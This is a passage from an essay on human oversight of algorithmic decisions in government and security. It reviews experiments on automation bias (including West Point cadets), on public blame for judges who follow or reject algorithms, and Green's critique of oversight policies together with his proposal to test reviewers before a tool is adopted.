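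The switching figures also include people who took good advice, so a switch isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing at random would have averaged 2.5. Someone with that record has good reason to listen to a well-tested system. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice only 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right, which seems sensible. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

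A well-tested human analyst persuaded participants most often, but when the adviser was still in testing, they were more willing to follow an AI than a human.

### Bad advice at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time, to isolate automation bias, they looked at easier rounds, in which participants could check the plane against a guide, and counted how often participants switched to a wrong answer that the AI had suggested.

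After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the comparison group. The margins of error don't overlap. Cadets had got 77% of their practice rounds right, against 52% for the others, so they probably started with more correct answers that wrong advice could change. Cadets switched their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it wasn't, while the comparison group barely distinguished between the two.

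Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed. Both mistakes have led to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile system's automated identification failed and three people died. In 1988, the crew of the *USS Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

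Kahn and colleagues expected cadets to show less aversion than civilians but found no difference. They counted a rejection of correct advice in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the civilians'. This null result is hard to interpret because the rejections seem to include cases where someone identified the plane correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it. With five easy rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in any round, 702 people would produce about 1,560 rounds with AI advice. The analysis contains 1,592, so it evidently includes rounds in which the AI's advice matched the participant's own answer.

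The lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, but the study can't establish that military training caused it. People who choose West Point may differ from other students before they arrive. The cadets were mostly men, while the comparison group was mostly women. The comparison group also took the test three years earlier, when people had less experience with AI. Teaching a course on AI to a randomly chosen half of the cadets before testing them all would be more informative.

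The task also measured only commission errors. Participants couldn't change an answer unless they had received advice, so the researchers couldn't record omission errors. A cadet who is good at rejecting wrong suggestions might still rely on Maven to flag outdated intelligence, as some Centcom staff reportedly did.

### When the advice fits a stereotype

In Dutch experiments, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert who gives the same advice. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The comparison does not rule out that participants followed bad advice from both sources.

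A second experiment got the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. Again, there was no significant difference between human and algorithmic advice.

An overall acceptance rate can hide selective adherence. Suppose a border officer handles 100 referrals of travellers from each of two groups, and half the referrals in each group are mistaken. He accepts 90 from one group and 50 from the other. His overall rate is 70%, which looks like healthy scepticism, but he sends at least 40 innocent people from the first group to be interviewed. To notice this, his supervisor would have to compare acceptance rates by group and check how the referrals turned out.

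ICE officials overrode release recommendations far more readily than detention ones. This selectivity resembles the Dutch result, except that it reflected a preference for detention rather than an ethnic stereotype. The officials were also under political pressure that the volunteers in the Netherlands didn't face.

In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue that research on government AI has to take both cognitive biases and organisational problems seriously. An experiment on bias alone would have missed the organisational problems that were half the explanation in the ICE case.

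### Blame for a judge's mistake

Legal scholars have worried that algorithms give officials political cover. If something goes wrong, an official who followed a recommendation can point to it, while one who rejected it has left a record of the warning she ignored. If the public would blame the second official more, even a sceptical official has a reason to follow the recommendation.

In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran an experiment with 2,765 American adults. Everyone read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In one version, the judge decides alone. In the others, the judge has advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either follows a recommendation of probation or rejects a recommendation of prison. Participants then rated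 how much they blamed the judge.

Following the algorithm raised blame by 9% of the scale compared with deciding alone, and rejecting it raised blame by 6%. The two increases did not differ significantly from each other. Before analysing the data, the researchers had predicted that following the algorithm would reduce blame and rejecting it would increase blame. Whether the advice came from a machine or a person made no significant difference. The effects were small, and the researchers found no impact on people's willingness to vote for the judge.

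Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. Officials who point to an algorithm's recommendation may therefore lead the public to blame the algorithm too, without reducing the blame they receive themselves.

A second experiment with 1,423 people found no significant difference in blame among a judge who decided alone, one who followed the algorithm and one who rejected it. The estimates again leaned towards more blame for the judge who followed the algorithm. Ozer and colleagues therefore have good evidence that using an algorithm does not greatly protect a judge from blame, but only weak evidence that it increases the blame.

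Participants who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more for rejecting the algorithm than those who trusted experts least. Participants who thought a judge who followed the algorithm had failed to use their own judgement assigned more blame. This perception accounted for about two-thirds of the effect of following the advice, but that share was under 2% of the blame scale, and the researchers advise caution about it.

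The experiment covered only the mistake of releasing someone dangerous, because no one can know what an imprisoned man would have done if the judge had released him. But many errors in security work are the opposite, such as holding an innocent traveller or arresting the wrong man after a face search. In those cases, people might be either more or less forgiving of an officer who followed a machine's advice. A judge is also a named and independent official, while most border officers are neither.

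### The blame that officials expect

Officials act on the blame they expect, which may differ from the blame the public would assign. Ozer and colleagues describe a study of bail in Kentucky by Alex Albright, who found that a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect part of the blame for a mistake to fall on the recommendation. If so, they may expect more protection from blame than the public would give them. But judges could behave the same way simply because they found the recommendation informative.

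Public opinion may also be the wrong thing to measure. A school therapist told The New Yorker that he would be unlikely to go against an AI's assessment that a student might be suicidal, because of the potential liability. A public opinion survey would do little to reassure him. An ICE officer might worry most about the supervisor who reads his reasons for disagreeing with the tool.

No participant in these experiments had a career at stake. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of a course for completing the survey, regardless of their answers. They had no quota to meet or backlog to clear, and the practice rounds showed them when they were wrong, whereas a border officer may never learn which of the travellers he referred were innocent. Pressure at work could make officials accept advice they privately doubt, but an officer who knows that investigators may read the file could also check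 more carefully than a volunteer.

Some deference comes from standing procedures rather than psychology. Kahn and colleagues point out that if these procedures require soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from senior officers' choices. They think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to review Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and attribute its use to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Either way, testing individual officers for automation bias would miss their superiors' decision about how far to trust the system.

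The Home Office could study these pressures directly. Its caseworkers have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, so it could require a randomly chosen half of them to explain both and plant known errors in everyone's queue. To reliably detect an improvement from catching 50% of the errors to catching 60%, it would need about 390 planted errors in each group, or roughly 40 caseworkers with ten errors each, and somewhat more in practice because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Unlike a survey, this experiment would measure how real officials respond to their own paperwork and managers.

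### Forty-one policies that rely on a reviewer

Governments have generally required human oversight without such tests. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and ten of those concern risk tools used in American criminal justice and child protection. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

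Green first finds that most research contradicts the assumption behind all three approaches. People are generally bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides often make its results worse. London police judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, and in several studies they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

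The usual remedies have also had limited success. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green compares an overseer's position to the older problem of having a person supervise a machine that agencies bought because it outperformed people. To correct the machine's predictions, the overseer has to be better than it at the task in the cases where it fails.

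Oversight is still possible. A machine can be better on average and still make mistakes that a person with other information would notice, as the police records office would have done with Klein's file. Green himself cites a study in which staff overrode many of the errors made by the child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

His second finding is that human review, because it sounds reassuring, makes a poor tool easier to adopt and shifts blame from the officials and vendors who chose the tool to the person using it. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. After Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit, the companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the people who had used it.

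In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it can change some sentences, and it then has to be good enough to deserve that influence.

Ozer and colleagues' results complicate this second finding. If the public blames a judge about as much with an algorithm as without one, the algorithm doesn't shield the person who signs the decision. This is compatible with Green's claim about the people higher up, but the experiment didn't test whether human review protects the managers who bought the tool.

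### Testing reviewers before adopting the tool

Green doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide without a human reviewer. He proposes that an agency justify a tool in writing before using it. The agency would first show that the tool doesn't cross a "red line" by violating basic rights. Green counts police facial recognition among the uses that governments should ban. The agency would then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

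| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit | People only |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit |

The agency would have to test people and the algorithm together wherever it planned to combine them. Developers would start with laypeople, who are cheap to recruit, and then test the staff who would use the tool. The agency would adopt the tool only if it improved decisions and staff could do the checking expected of them. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring overrides for racial disparities. It would also monitor whether staff still felt responsible for their decisions, because earlier research found that automation can weaken people's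 sense of control and responsibility.

The public or an elected body would then review the agency's report and decide whether to approve the tool. Green models this process on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

The most serious difficulty is that officials working without an algorithm have usually never passed a test like this. Green cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than public servants. A tool with a mediocre reviewer could therefore still be better than the unaided official it would replace, in which case each month of testing would prolong the use of the worse process. Green answers that rejecting a tool doesn't commit an agency to the status quo, since it can reform the process in other ways. His test can also compare the two arrangements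 if some staff work without the algorithm. This would show which is better, but the delay is still a drawback, especially where the existing process leaves people in danger.

Kahn and colleagues' research followed the sequence Green recommends, with the public first and future officers second, though it wasn't designed to test his proposal. Their results illustrate why the second step is necessary. An agency that had tested only young civilians would have expected people to follow bad advice more than twice as often as the cadets did. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, so a first test like this needn't delay a purchase for long. An agency would still have to repeat the test with its own tool, its own staff and a realistic workload.

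Security agencies would find it harder to get public approval. The Home Office keeps IPIC's criteria secret, and an army won't publish how it selects targets. A committee of legislators with security clearance could examine the full report, although that would give the public less of a say than Green wants. The agency could still publish how many planted errors its reviewers caught and how long they had for each case, since neither figure would help a smuggler get a lower score.
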